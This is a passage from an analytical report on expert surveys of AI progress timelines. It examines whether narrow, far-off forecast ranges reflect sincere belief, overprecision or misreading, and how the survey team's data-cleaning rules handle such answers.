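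Ticking "never" for the 90% date means that the chance never rises as high as 90%, not that machines will never get there. Of those 28 people, at least 21 did not tick "never" for the 50% date, so most of them apparently thought the milestone more likely than not. In a survey without a "never" box, they would have had no true answer to the question about the 90% date.

A tight triple leaves little room for doubt that full automation is possible. Someone who answers 95, 100 and 105 years is at least 90% sure that it will be possible within 105 years. Anyone who sees even a 15% chance that machines will never be able to do every job could not give a 90% date. Writers who call AGI impossible are therefore poor examples of the belief that a tight, distant answer expresses.

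Some doubters who find no suitable box for "never" may type 1,000 three times instead, meaning "not in any future worth discussing". Their belief is sincere, but the answer would count as narrow and far-off.

### How a sequence of stages narrows the range

A person could have good reasons for giving a date that is both late and fairly precise. The simplest is that the milestone requires many stages, one after another. Some will take longer than expected and others less time, and over a long sequence these errors partly cancel out.

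Researchers do think about AI this way. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature, because any such system would depend on intermediate capabilities that aren't yet adequate. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If each of the six problems needed one such idea, and researchers had to solve them one at a time, all six would take 60 to 120 years.

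To see how the range narrows, suppose there are k independent stages, each with the same constant hazard and an average length of m years. The expected total is km years. Each stage has a standard deviation of m years, and because the variances of independent stages add up, the total has a variance of km² and a standard deviation of √k × m. As a fraction of the expected total, the standard deviation is 1/√k, which is 100% for one stage, 32% for ten and 10% for a hundred.

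The table gives the dates that result when the stages are long enough to make the median 100 years:

| Stages | Average length of each | t10, t50, t90 (years) | t90/t10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 years | 15, 100, 332 | 22 |
| 2 | 60 years | 32, 100, 232 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 18 years | 56, 100, 164 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 years | 64, 100, 147 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 2.5 years | 81, 100, 122 | 1.5 |
| 650 | 8 weeks | 95, 100, 105 | 1.1 |

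On this model, answers of 40, 70 and 100 years are easy to understand, because eight stages averaging about nine years each would give 42, 70 and 107. But answers of 95, 100 and 105 would need 650 stages averaging only about eight weeks each, and it is hard to imagine a researcher having such a list in mind.

A narrow range would also require knowing the number of stages. Ford writes that many of his interviewees saw an unknown number of hurdles on the way to AGI. Someone who thinks there could be 5 to 20 stages of similar length has a fourfold range in total time, even before allowing for uncertainty about how long each one takes. The forum post with the six problems doesn't claim precision either, since its writer thinks progress in basic science is hard to predict.

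FAOL may depend on occupations being automated in parallel rather than in sequence. Engineers can work on robot surgeons and robot plumbers at the same time, and the milestone arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable. Adding occupations also narrows the range, but much more slowly than adding sequential steps does. With ten independent occupations that share the same constant hazard, t90/t10 is 2.9. With a thousand, it is still about 1.5. An answer of 95, 100 and 105 years would require more than ten trillion occupations.

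### When the stages share causes

All these figures assume that the lengths of the stages are independent. In practice, many research problems share the same laboratories, budgets and chips. If funding collapses in the 2040s, every later stage may take longer, and the delays will add up instead of cancelling out.

Stages may also share an obstacle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the field's central disagreement is arguably over whether larger models will keep improving and whether the resulting abilities will be enough for general intelligence. If so, several of the six problems may be solved at around the same time, but otherwise all six may remain difficult for the same reason.

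The effect is large even when the connection is weak. If the lengths of any two stages have a correlation of ρ, the relative spread of the total is

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

As the number of stages grows, this approaches √ρ and never falls below it. Correlated stages therefore narrow the range no more than 1/ρ independent stages would. With a correlation of 0.1, 650 stages narrow the range about as much as ten independent ones, and the dates spread from 95, 100 and 105 to roughly 64, 100 and 147. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five independent stages and a ratio of about 3.3.

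The stages model can therefore justify a ratio of 2.5 fairly easily, with about eight independent stages, or twenty with a correlation of just under 0.1. A ratio of 2 needs about 14 independent stages, which someone with a detailed picture of the research ahead might defend. A ratio of 1.5, where answers start to count as tight under the working rule, needs about 40 independent stages, and if the correlation is above 0.025, no number of stages is enough. For an answer of 95, 100 and 105 years, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0015, which would mean a century of shared funding, hardware and ideas had almost no common effect on the pace of research.

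The model therefore explains many distant answers, but very few that are also narrow. A respondent may still sincerely believe in 95, 100 and 105, since people can hold beliefs that no model supports, and the survey would then have recorded that person's opinion correctly. There might be good reasons for the late date, but the ten-year range would have to come from something else.

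## The case that these answers are overconfident or improvised

A person can understand a question and still have no answer ready. A researcher asked when machines will be able to do every job may settle on 100 years because it is a round number that sounds far enough away. She also has to give a 10% date and a 90% date, so she moves five years either way and writes 95, 100 and 105. She has read the question correctly and written what she meant, but her range is much narrower than her knowledge supports, which psychologists call overprecision.

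Researchers have been measuring overconfidence for more than fifty years, mostly with questions whose answers can be looked up. Their results show how strong it is, and so whether it could lead an expert to give a ten-year range for something a century away.

### How often people's ranges miss

The best-known early experiment, reported in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), tested how well untrained people could put ranges around quantities they didn't know. As Block and Harper explain in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), each person gave a lower quartile, with a 25% chance of being above the truth, and an upper quartile, with a 25% chance of being below it. The truth should fall between the two half the time, but it did so only about a third of the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*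 (2025) quotes this finding in a passage that also warns that people and questions varied a lot, so telling everyone to widen their ranges would not be enough.

People do worse when asked for wider ranges. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments of the period and found that 20 to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Feedback helped a little. In one replication of Alpert and Raiffa's work, the ranges missed 38 to 48% of the time before people saw their results and at least 30% afterwards.

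People give overly narrow ranges even when they have relevant data. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people forecast quantities such as the US consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would never have missed if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range.

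The usual explanation is anchoring and adjustment, an idea from psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People start from a single best guess, move away from it to find the ends of the range, and stop too soon. The researcher who writes 95, 100 and 105 would be an extreme case.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a suggestion by the psychologist Gordon Pitz that people work through a complicated problem one part at a time and, to keep it manageable, treat each answer as settled before starting the next. This fits technology forecasts well. A respondent who imagines a long series of research stages could add up a best guess for each and forget that every guess was uncertain. The resulting date would be far off and look precise, but the precision would not come from the stages being independent, which could justify it.

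In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that experts were about as overconfident as novices. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges about both the IT industry and the university. People's ranges on their own subject were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

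Motives can also make people's ranges too narrow. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people's 50% ranges on political topics contained the truth 46.6% of the time, and partisans' ranges contained it 44.2% of the time. When the same people guessed a number that a computer would draw at random, their 50% ranges were slightly too wide, containing the number 54.6% of the time. People can evidently give wide enough ranges when they can see that the outcome is random.

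### One range or separate dates

The wording of the request greatly affects how overconfident people's ranges are. Soll and Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), asked for estimates of facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave two separate numbers, one with a 90% chance of being too low and one with a 90% chance of being too high. These two numbers also enclose an 80% range, so the two methods should agree. But people were more overconfident when they gave a single range, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020). In one such comparison, reported in a post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, the answer fell within 39% of the single ranges and 57% of the ranges formed from separate numbers.

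ESPAI's fixed-probabilities framing is closer to the second method, because respondents give a separate date for each probability. Its answers should therefore be less overprecise than the worst laboratory results.

People do better still when the experimenter supplies the values and they supply the probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a 1975 experiment in which small groups of students judged 20 quantities. The 98% ranges missed the answer 34% of the time for students who gave a value for each stated probability, but only 5% of the time for those who gave a probability for each stated value. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) similarly reports that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer instead of producing one themselves.

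This contrast closely matches ESPAI's two framings. An answer can be both narrow and far off only in the fixed-probabilities framing, which uses the method that makes ranges too narrow.

Other researchers have tried to reduce overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, through training or different questions. Haran divided all possible values into intervals and asked for the probability of each, which reduced overprecision and sometimes removed it. Hu and Simmons (2019) call this approach a promising recent suggestion. *How To Survey Confidence* describes a procedure in which experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then say how confident they are in the range. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

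Some of the measured overprecision may come from the experiments themselves. A comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that most of these studies don't reward people for giving honest ranges. A narrow range is also more informative, so people may accept a higher risk of being wrong to give one. ESPAI didn't reward honest ranges either, since it paid participants $50, or an equivalent reward, whatever they answered.

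### From known facts to dates a century away

Someone who doesn't know when the first balloon flew is uncertain about a fact that other people know, but the date of full automation also depends on discoveries, investments and wars that haven't happened yet. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, draw a related distinction between uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, and report that people reason differently about the two. Respondents may give wide ranges if they think of full automation as a matter of chance, like the random number, but the balloon results are a better guide if they treat its date as a fact they are trying to work out.

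Experiments on forecasts suggest that overprecision gets worse the further ahead people predict. In one that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 32 graduate students ran a simulated factory for 17 "days" and made predictions up to three days ahead. The true value fell outside their extreme limits 7% of the time for the next day, 24% for two days ahead and 32% for three. The students knew less about the later days but apparently didn't widen their ranges enough to reflect that. They also didn't improve over the course of the game.

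If the same thing happens over decades, ranges for the next century could be far too narrow. But a hundred years is far longer than three simulated days, and no experiment can cover the difference. Nobody has yet been able to compare a set of century-long technology forecasts with what happened.

Weather forecasters show that overconfidence isn't inevitable. In the larger of two American studies, 21% of the next day's high temperatures fell outside the forecasters' ranges, when 25% should have. These forecasters had made predictions with probabilities for years and learned the results within a day. But in another study, forecasters predicting up to five days ahead did badly. AI researchers get no such practice with dates a century away, so the laboratory subjects are probably a better comparison for them than the weather forecasters.

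### Answers that change with the question

In ESPAI's 2023 results, Grace and colleagues found that the half of respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. If respondents had already worked out how likely each date was, the choice of question wouldn't have mattered, since both kinds of answer would describe the same curve.

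The 2016 survey had produced a similar gap. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability at 40 years gave 30%. Respondents were randomly assigned to a framing, so the wording probably caused the gap. Grace had also found the effect in most of her team's tests with online workers, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers.

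Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI moves the dates even more. The 50% dates for the two have been more than sixty years apart in every edition of the survey (in 2023, they were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL). In 2016, among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for human-level performance in all occupations.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for this second gap, so it doesn't prove that respondents were making up their answers. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But respondents may see the milestones as less closely connected than the survey team does, or other differences may matter, such as the assumption about undisrupted science and the questions about particular occupations that come before FAOL. The comparison of 17 and 34 years is stronger evidence of improvisation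 because it keeps the milestone the same.

Another result, however, suggests that the HLMI answers aren't arbitrary. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI. The exercise was rough, though, and a single area can reach human level long before machines can do every task.

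Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. In 2023, respondents' dates varied widely, yet 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, which gave them one less reason to doubt their own estimates.

All this shows that many central dates were unsettled, but not that the ranges around them were narrow, because a respondent with no firm view could just as easily have given a wide range, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 years.

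### Round numbers

The survey summaries show clear signs of rounding. In 2016, the median times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 15, 40 and 100 years for HLMI, and 50, 90 and 200 years for all occupations. The 2023 median, 15th-percentile and 85th-percentile dates for FAOL are also all multiples of five, and all but one are multiples of ten. If respondents had used all whole numbers equally, about one summary figure in five would be a multiple of five.

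These figures suggest that few respondents worked out a date to the nearest year. They can't show how many people typed exactly 50 or 100, because that would take a count of the individual answers.

Rounding doesn't usually make a range tight. Someone who thinks in steps of 50 years would choose 50, 100 and 150, where the last number is 3 times the first. Someone who thinks in steps of ten would choose 90, 100 and 110, where it is about 1.2 times the first. Very coarse rounding can produce three identical dates, since 80, 100 and 130 all become 100 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If the answer is 95, 100 and 105, rounding explains the 100 but not why the other two numbers are so close to it.

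### People who forecast AI for a living

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds detailed models of AI progress and publishes its researchers' own views beside the results. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gives a 10% chance that an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project will exist by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Counted from the end of 2025, when the project published the forecast, those are waits of about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. The last is about 39 times the first, well above the ratio of 22 that a constant hazard would give.

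In January 2026, Lifland's range for superintelligence, a later milestone, was 2028 to 2165, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2027 to 2195. Both ranges span more than a century, although both forecasters expect rapid progress.

Lifland's dates also show how a forecaster can counter overprecision. With his chosen settings, the model's 90% date was 2062, but he moved it to 2085, mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050. A respondent who has 16 minutes for a whole survey is unlikely to allow separately for errors in their method.

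These forecasters are few and come from one organisation, and they expect early dates. Their wide ranges partly reflect a belief that progress will be fast unless something stops it, in which case the wait could be very long. Someone who expects full automation in a century has a different picture of the future, but it would still be odd if they could date it to within a decade when specialists can't do that for a milestone that may be only a few years away. The project itself says most experts don't seem to have thought much about AGI forecasting, and cites ESPAI's framing gap as evidence.

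### Milestones that AI has since met

Some ESPAI forecasts can already be checked. One task in the 2023 survey was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected this about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel, which puts the date for a 50% chance in the 2040s or later.

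AI did this within three years. In May 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. Another ESPAI task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, whose very hard problems already have known solutions. That is a different test, but a system that can settle such a long-standing open problem could very probably pass it.

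It is less clear whether AI has reached other milestones. One requires AI to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. AI hasn't reached HLMI or FAOL.

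Suppose a respondent in October 2023 had answered 95, 100 and 105 years for the mathematics problem. If the first 10% is spread evenly over the 95 years, that answer gives AI about a 0.3% chance of succeeding by May 2026. This was a very bad forecast, but a respondent who read the question correctly could still have made it.

The result also provides little evidence about the narrow range. A respondent who answered 60, 200 and 1,000 years would have given the same event a chance of about 0.4%, which is almost as bad. Both respondents were wrong because they didn't expect the event for decades.

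Scoring only the milestones that AI has met would also be unfair to people who gave late dates. Every milestone met by now arrived within about three years of the survey, so such a test can only reward early forecasts. A fair score has to include the milestones AI hasn't met and allow for connections between milestones, since a breakthrough in reasoning could let AI meet several mathematical ones at once.

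### Whether overprecision is strong enough

Hit rates can be used to estimate how much too narrow the ranges are. If errors follow a bell curve around people's best guesses, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre. A range that contains the truth only 39% of the time extends only 0.51 standard deviations, so it is about 40% as wide as it should be. Soll and Klayman report the same figure for their narrowest ranges. The table applies this calculation to several of the results above.

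| Who gave the ranges, and how | Should contain the truth | Did contain it | Width compared with what was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, 1969, quartiles | 50% | about 33% | 64% |
| Single range | 80% | 39% | 40% |
| Two separate numbers | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| IT professionals and students | 90% | about 50% | 41% |
| Experts, confidence rated last | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| Weather forecasters, next day | 75% | 79% | 109% |

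Suppose a respondent's knowledge would justify answers of 42, 70 and 107 years, the dates that eight independent research stages would give. If their range is only 40% as wide as it should be, the dates become about 59, 70 and 85. The ratio of the last date to the first falls from 2.5 to 1.4, and the answer counts as tight and distant under the working rule. At 62%, the figure for separate numbers, the dates become about 53, 70 and 93, and the ratio of 1.8 narrowly misses. Ordinary overprecision can therefore turn a reasonable long forecast into a moderately tight one, even if the respondent reads the question correctly and doesn't expect the hazard to jump suddenly.

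An answer of 95, 100 and 105 years is much harder to justify. Ten independent stages with a median of 100 years would justify an 80% range from 64 to 147. The respondent's range is 12% as wide, and under the ten-stage model it would contain the true date only about 12% of the time. If the respondent's knowledge supports only a constant hazard, the chance falls to about 3.5%. In the experiments, ranges that should have been right 80% of the time were right as little as 39% of the time.

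Those hit rates are averages, though, and Alpert and Raiffa found large differences between people. A survey with hundreds of answers will include some respondents far more overprecise than average, so a few answers like 95, 100 and 105 wouldn't be surprising.

Such a range could also arise if a respondent used the same five-year step for every milestone, answering 5, 10 and 15 years for truck drivers, 20, 25 and 30 for surgeons, and 95, 100 and 105 for full automation. Five years either way is reasonable for something a decade off, but absurdly narrow for something a century off. The factory experiment makes this explanation believable, because predictions in it got worse with distance.

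Most respondents don't seem to give equally wide ranges for near and distant events. In 2016 the median 10% and 90% dates were 85 years apart for HLMI and 150 years apart for the automation of all occupations, so the typical gap grew as the dates moved further away. The individual answers would show whether the people who gave ten-year ranges for full automation also gave ten-year ranges for truck drivers.

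## How survey teams filter for misunderstanding, and what gets through

Before combining ESPAI's answers into a forecast, Grace and colleagues remove those they judge invalid and change others to what they think the respondent meant. These steps target misunderstanding and careless typing, not overconfidence. An answer with a narrow, far-off date range that stays in the data has therefore passed some tests for misreading, but such an answer may always pass those tests, even when the respondent misread the question.

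### Testing the questions before launch

Survey teams can prevent some misreadings by testing their questions first. AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud, as they take the survey, what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer. In 2023 the team tested its new questions in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

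The timing questions are older, and their layout guards against some mistakes. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the word "years" or a percent sign appears beside the answer boxes for HLMI and FAOL. The FAOL questions include two instructions to consider feasibility and not adoption.

Interviews are good at finding common misreadings but can miss rare ones. Suppose a team interviews 20 people. If one person in ten misreads a question, the team has an 88% chance of interviewing at least one person who does. If only one in fifty misreads it, the chance falls to 33%, but in a survey with 390 answers to that question, about eight would still come from people who misread it. People may also read more carefully with an interviewer listening than they do alone, halfway through a 16-minute survey.

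When a team fixes a flawed question, the new answers are harder to compare with earlier ones. ESPAI therefore keeps its questions almost identical across editions. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* reworded many of them, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts warns in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable as a result.

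### What the team removed

In 2023 the team applied its filters to 17,793 milestone answers from 2,752 respondents. One answer here means a respondent's full set of three numbers for one milestone. Grace and colleagues give these counts for the two latest published editions:

| Reason for removal | Answers, 2023 | People, 2023 | Answers, 2022 | People, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 555 | 206 | 92 | 38 |
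| Probabilities added up to 100, from someone who gave falling ones elsewhere | 117 | 67 | 27 | 16 |
| No numeric probability | 21 | not stated | 6 | not stated |
| No numeric year | 95 | not stated | 15 | not stated |
| Incomplete | 568 | 185 | 79 | 36 |

Assuming no answer is counted in two rows, the team removed 1,356 answers in 2023, or 7.6% of the total. In 2022 it removed 219 out of 5,218, or 4.2%. Answers with falling probabilities and incomplete answers both became more common. In 2023 the team invited authors from six venues instead of two, which may have brought in people less used to this kind of question, but that is a guess.

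The team had its two main rules before the 2023 results came in, so it did not invent them to suit the results. AI Impacts described both rules in its report on the 2022 survey, which it last updated in May 2023, five months before the new answers came in. Grace and colleagues also preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, filing their plans publicly in advance.

### Probabilities that fall over time

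Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 60% chance of happening within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 10% within 50. Anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20, so the chances can't fall as the period gets longer. The survey team removes this answer because no belief about AI fits it.

The rule also applies in the fixed-probabilities framing, where the respondent supplies the dates. Someone who answers 105 years for a 10% chance, 100 for 50% and 95 for 90% has given the milestone a lower chance of happening by a later date. The rule excludes this answer, but it allows 95, 100 and 105 years for the same three probabilities.

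This filter is the safest because an analyst can apply it without any opinion about when AI will reach the milestone. AI Impacts describes the removed answers as logically impossible in a way that implies a misunderstanding.

An HLMI probability that falls over time is almost certainly a mistake, but the question's wording leaves a small chance that it isn't. Respondents to the FAOL question give the chance of full automation "within the next 10/20/50 years", which cannot fall as the period gets longer. Respondents to the HLMI question give the chance that HLMI "exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years, and machines that exist in 20 years might no longer exist in 40, after a war or a worldwide ban. However, respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes most such cases.

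A stricter form could have rejected decreasing numbers as people typed them. The data would have been tidier, but confused respondents could have rearranged their numbers until the form accepted them, which would have hidden their confusion. ESPAI's answer boxes accepted almost anything, including words, so signs of confusion remained in the data.

### Probabilities that add up to 100

Some respondents appear to treat the three boxes as covering separate periods, entering one probability for the first 10 years, another for years 10 to 20, and a third for years 20 to 50. If they are sure the milestone will arrive within 50 years, their three numbers will add up to 100.

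One question in the 2022 questionnaire, about the long-run impact of HLMI, does ask for five probabilities "adding to 100%" and shows a running total. It comes in the third of seven blocks, and the questions about when AI will manage particular tasks come in the fifth. Some respondents may have kept making their answers add to 100% when they reached the later questions.

Someone who understands the question can still give probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 50. If people answer in multiples of 10%, there are 286 possible sets of three probabilities that never decrease over time, and 14 of them add up to 100%. If people chose every set equally often, about 5% of valid answers would reach that total by coincidence.

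The team therefore removes such an answer only if the same person gave falling probabilities for another milestone. It reasons that the falling probabilities, which are impossible, show how the person reads the boxes, and that the total of 100 suggests they were still reading them that way.

A rough calculation supports this. If the 206 people who gave falling probabilities answered as many questions as everyone else, they gave about 1,330 answers. Removing the 555 impossible ones leaves about 780, of which 117 (15%) added up to 100. Only 5% would be expected to do so by coincidence, so most of the 117 were probably misreadings, though around 40 may have been valid answers from people who made a mistake on another question.

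The rule can't identify anyone who misreads every question but never gives a falling set. They might answer 20%, 30% and 50%, meaning that the milestone has an even chance of arriving within 20 years and is certain within 50. The survey records an even chance only at 50 years, so the misreading makes the forecast later, and nothing on the list removes such answers.

Among respondents who misread the question, those who expect a long wait are the most likely to pass the filter. If they take each box as the chance of the milestone arriving in that period alone, rather than by that date, those who expect it soon will put the biggest number first, and their falling numbers will reveal the mistake. Those who expect it late will put the biggest number last, which looks like a normal answer. Suppose that, on each question, the chance of giving falling numbers is 40% for a confused respondent who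 expects AI soon and 10% for one who expects it late. Over six questions, the first would have about a 5% chance of never giving falling numbers and the second about a 53% chance, so the filter would catch nearly all the confused respondents who expect AI soon but only about half of those who expect it late.

None of this helps with answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, where the narrow, far-off date ranges appear. In that framing the survey supplies the probabilities, and 10, 50 and 90 always add up to 150. Respondents could make a similar mistake with the dates by counting each later date from the one before it instead of from the survey. Someone who means 40, 60 and 90 years would then enter 40, 20 and 30, and the team would remove the answer because the second date comes before the first. But someone who means 20, 50 and 90 years would enter 20, 30 and 40, and the team would keep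 that answer because the dates are in order.

### Missing numbers and "never"

In 2023, the survey team removed 568 answers because they were incomplete, more than for any other reason. Only one question was mandatory, but respondents rarely skipped the others. The most skipped question asked, in the fixed-probabilities framing, how many years it would be until AI researchers' own jobs were fully automatable. People with no view of the date could have left it blank, but 90.3% of those who saw the question answered it.

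The team keeps answers in words or symbols when their meaning is clear, turning "10%" into 10 and "<20" into 20, and removes the ones it can't interpret. Changing "<20" to 20 loses a little information, since the respondent presumably expects the milestone in less than 20 years.

The survey team also keeps answers of "never" and "infinity". In 2022 it recorded them as the largest number of years that any other respondent gave, so their value depended on someone else's answer. In 2023 it recorded them as a fixed 100,000,000 years, and Grace and colleagues say that their analysis was insensitive to the exact figure.

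Very few people seem to have typed "never". Each such entry raises the mean so much that the means Adamczewski lists give a rough count of them. For FAOL, which had some 390 answers, the means are consistent with about two "never" entries for the 10% date, three for the 50% date and four for the 90% date. For HLMI, which had more than twice as many answers, they are consistent with about four for the 90% date and none for the other two.

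That is at most about 1% of respondents. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which offered a box marked "never", 16.5% ticked it for the 90% date. The two surveys asked different people about differently worded milestones, a decade apart, so differences of opinion may explain part of the gap. But doubters are probably much more likely to tick a box than to type a word into a space labelled "years". Some doubters in ESPAI probably entered a very large number instead, and those answers are in the data as ordinary dates.

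Other respondents may have left a box empty. Two people might both think that full automation has a 10% chance within 100 years and a 50% chance within 500, and that the chance will never reach 90%. If one types "never" in the last box, the team records 100, 500 and 100,000,000 years. If the other leaves it blank, the team removes the whole answer as incomplete. The filter then discards a very wide range that the team would have kept if the person had typed "never".

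### Calendar years repaired to numbers of years

When a respondent enters a number between 2000 and 3000 where the question asks for years from now, the team assumes it is a calendar year and subtracts the year of the survey. In the 2023 data, 2033 becomes 10.

For tight, distant answers, this is the most useful rule on the list because it restores the range the respondent intended. If someone typed 2118, 2123 and 2128, the repaired answer is 95, 100 and 105, which is just as tight and distant as it would have been without the slip. So once the team has made this repair, a four-digit slip can't explain why an answer looks narrow. The rule doesn't apply to two-digit years such as 60, 70 and 80, so it can't rule out a slip in those answers.

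The repair introduces an error when someone really means a number of years in that interval. A sceptic who expects full automation in 2,500 years is recorded as expecting it in 477. The rule changes only numbers above 2000 and below 3000, so it leaves unchanged the most likely sincere answers of this size, 2,000 and 3,000, which people would give if they rounded to the nearest thousand. But if one person answered 2,000 years and another 2,500, the repair would reverse their order, and the more doubtful one would appear to expect the milestone about 1,500 years sooner than the other.

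Repairing one number can also spoil a respondent's whole set of three. Suppose a respondent answers 500, 1,000 and 2,500 years. Only 2,500 falls in the interval that the team treats as calendar years, so it becomes 477, and the 90% date now comes before the 10% date. If the team checks the order after the repair, it will remove the answer as logically impossible, although the respondent made no mistake. If it checks before the repair, the impossible answer stays in the data.

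Grace and colleagues don't state which comes first. Adamczewski reports that the original analysis used notebooks (files of code) that someone had to run by hand in a particular, undocumented order. He has since written and published a new codebase.

Answers that give a past year cause a smaller problem. The survey kept every task from the 2016 edition, whether or not the team thought AI had already achieved it. A respondent who considered a task finished might reasonably enter 2020, which the repair turns into minus 3 years. The published rules don't cover negative waits, and the gamma distribution that the team fits to each answer can't represent them.

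The paper doesn't report how many answers the team changed in this way. Sincere answers between 2,000 and 3,000 years are probably rare, and confusion between the two kinds of year is probably more common, so the rule is likely to correct more answers than it damages. Anyone studying very distant answers should still look at the numbers as respondents typed them, because the answers the rule wrongly changes are all very distant ones.

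### Where the paper disagrees with itself

Grace and colleagues describe their cleaning in two parts of the same appendix, and the counts differ. The table above uses the counts from the first part, where 206 people gave falling probabilities and 67 of them also gave answers adding up to 100. In the second part, those counts are 196 and 7.

If the first part's count of 117 removed answers is right, they can't have come from only 7 people. Each respondent saw four tasks, plus either the HLMI question alone or the FAOL question with five occupations. That is at most ten milestones each, or 70 answers from seven people. A dropped digit would explain the discrepancy between 7 and 67. The figure of 67 also fits the previous edition, in which the same rule affected 16 of 711 people, as both shares are a little over 2%.

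A similar check can't show whether 196 or 206 is correct, but the difference is too small to matter much. Rerunning the cleaning code on the original answers would settle both counts.

The two parts also differ on the correction for answers given as calendar years. The second part says the problem affects fixed-probabilities questions, but then says the team subtracted the survey year from answers to fixed-years questions. The later phrase is almost certainly a writing error, because respondents enter percentages in the fixed-years framing, and the correction belongs to the fixed-probabilities framing. Only checking the code would show whether the program has the same error. If it does, the data would still contain uncorrected calendar years, which would look like narrow, far-off date ranges.

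### What passes every rule

None of the published rules check how far away the three dates are or how close together they are. The table applies the rules to some answers from a 2023 respondent, assuming the calendar-year repair works as intended.

| What the respondent types | What the team does | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 100, 105 years | nothing | 95, 100, 105 |
| 105, 100, 95 years | removes it as impossible | nothing |
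| 2118, 2123, 2128 | subtracts 2023 | 95, 100, 105 |
| 60, 70, 80, meaning 2060, 2070, 2080 | nothing | 60, 70, 80 |
| 57, 67, 77 years, including 40 for adoption | nothing | 57, 67, 77 |
| 20%, 30%, 50%, with no falling set elsewhere | nothing | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| 20%, 30%, 50%, with a falling set elsewhere | removes it as a continued misreading | nothing |
| 100, 500, blank | removes it as incomplete | nothing |

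The order test is the only logical check that applies to dates, and it is easy to pass. Someone who misreads the question as asking about adoption, or who makes up a date and adds and subtracts five years, will still put the earliest date first. So when a narrow, far-off answer passes the filters, we can rule out a few obvious mistakes but very little else.

Apart from the rule about totals of 100, the team also judges answers one at a time, removing a person's impossible answers and keeping the rest. By the rough count used earlier, the 2023 data still include about 660 answers from people who gave at least one set of falling probabilities. Many of those answers may be fine, since a person can misread one question and understand the next, but as a group these respondents are less reliable than the others.

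#### Three identical dates

A respondent might enter 100, 100 and 100 years. Taken literally, this answer gives the milestone both a 10% and a 90% chance of happening within 100 years, which is a contradiction. Read charitably, it means the respondent feels sure that the milestone will happen in about the hundredth year and not before. The ratio t90/t10 is exactly 1, the narrowest range possible.

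The published rules remove sets of answers in which the probability falls, but they don't cover ties. Ties between probabilities must be acceptable, because 0% at 10, 20 and 50 years is a common and sensible answer in the fixed-years data. If ties between dates are treated the same way, three identical dates would also be kept. The paper doesn't confirm this, and a program that tests whether each date is later than the one before would remove them.

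How the code handles ties affects any count of narrow, far-off answers. A respondent can give identical dates by rounding to the nearest hundred, by typing one number to get through the page, or by counting each wait from the previous date, so that 50, 50 and 50 means 50, 100 and 150. The last is a misreading that hides an ordinary range, in which the longest wait is three times the shortest.

#### Why the team doesn't remove strange answers

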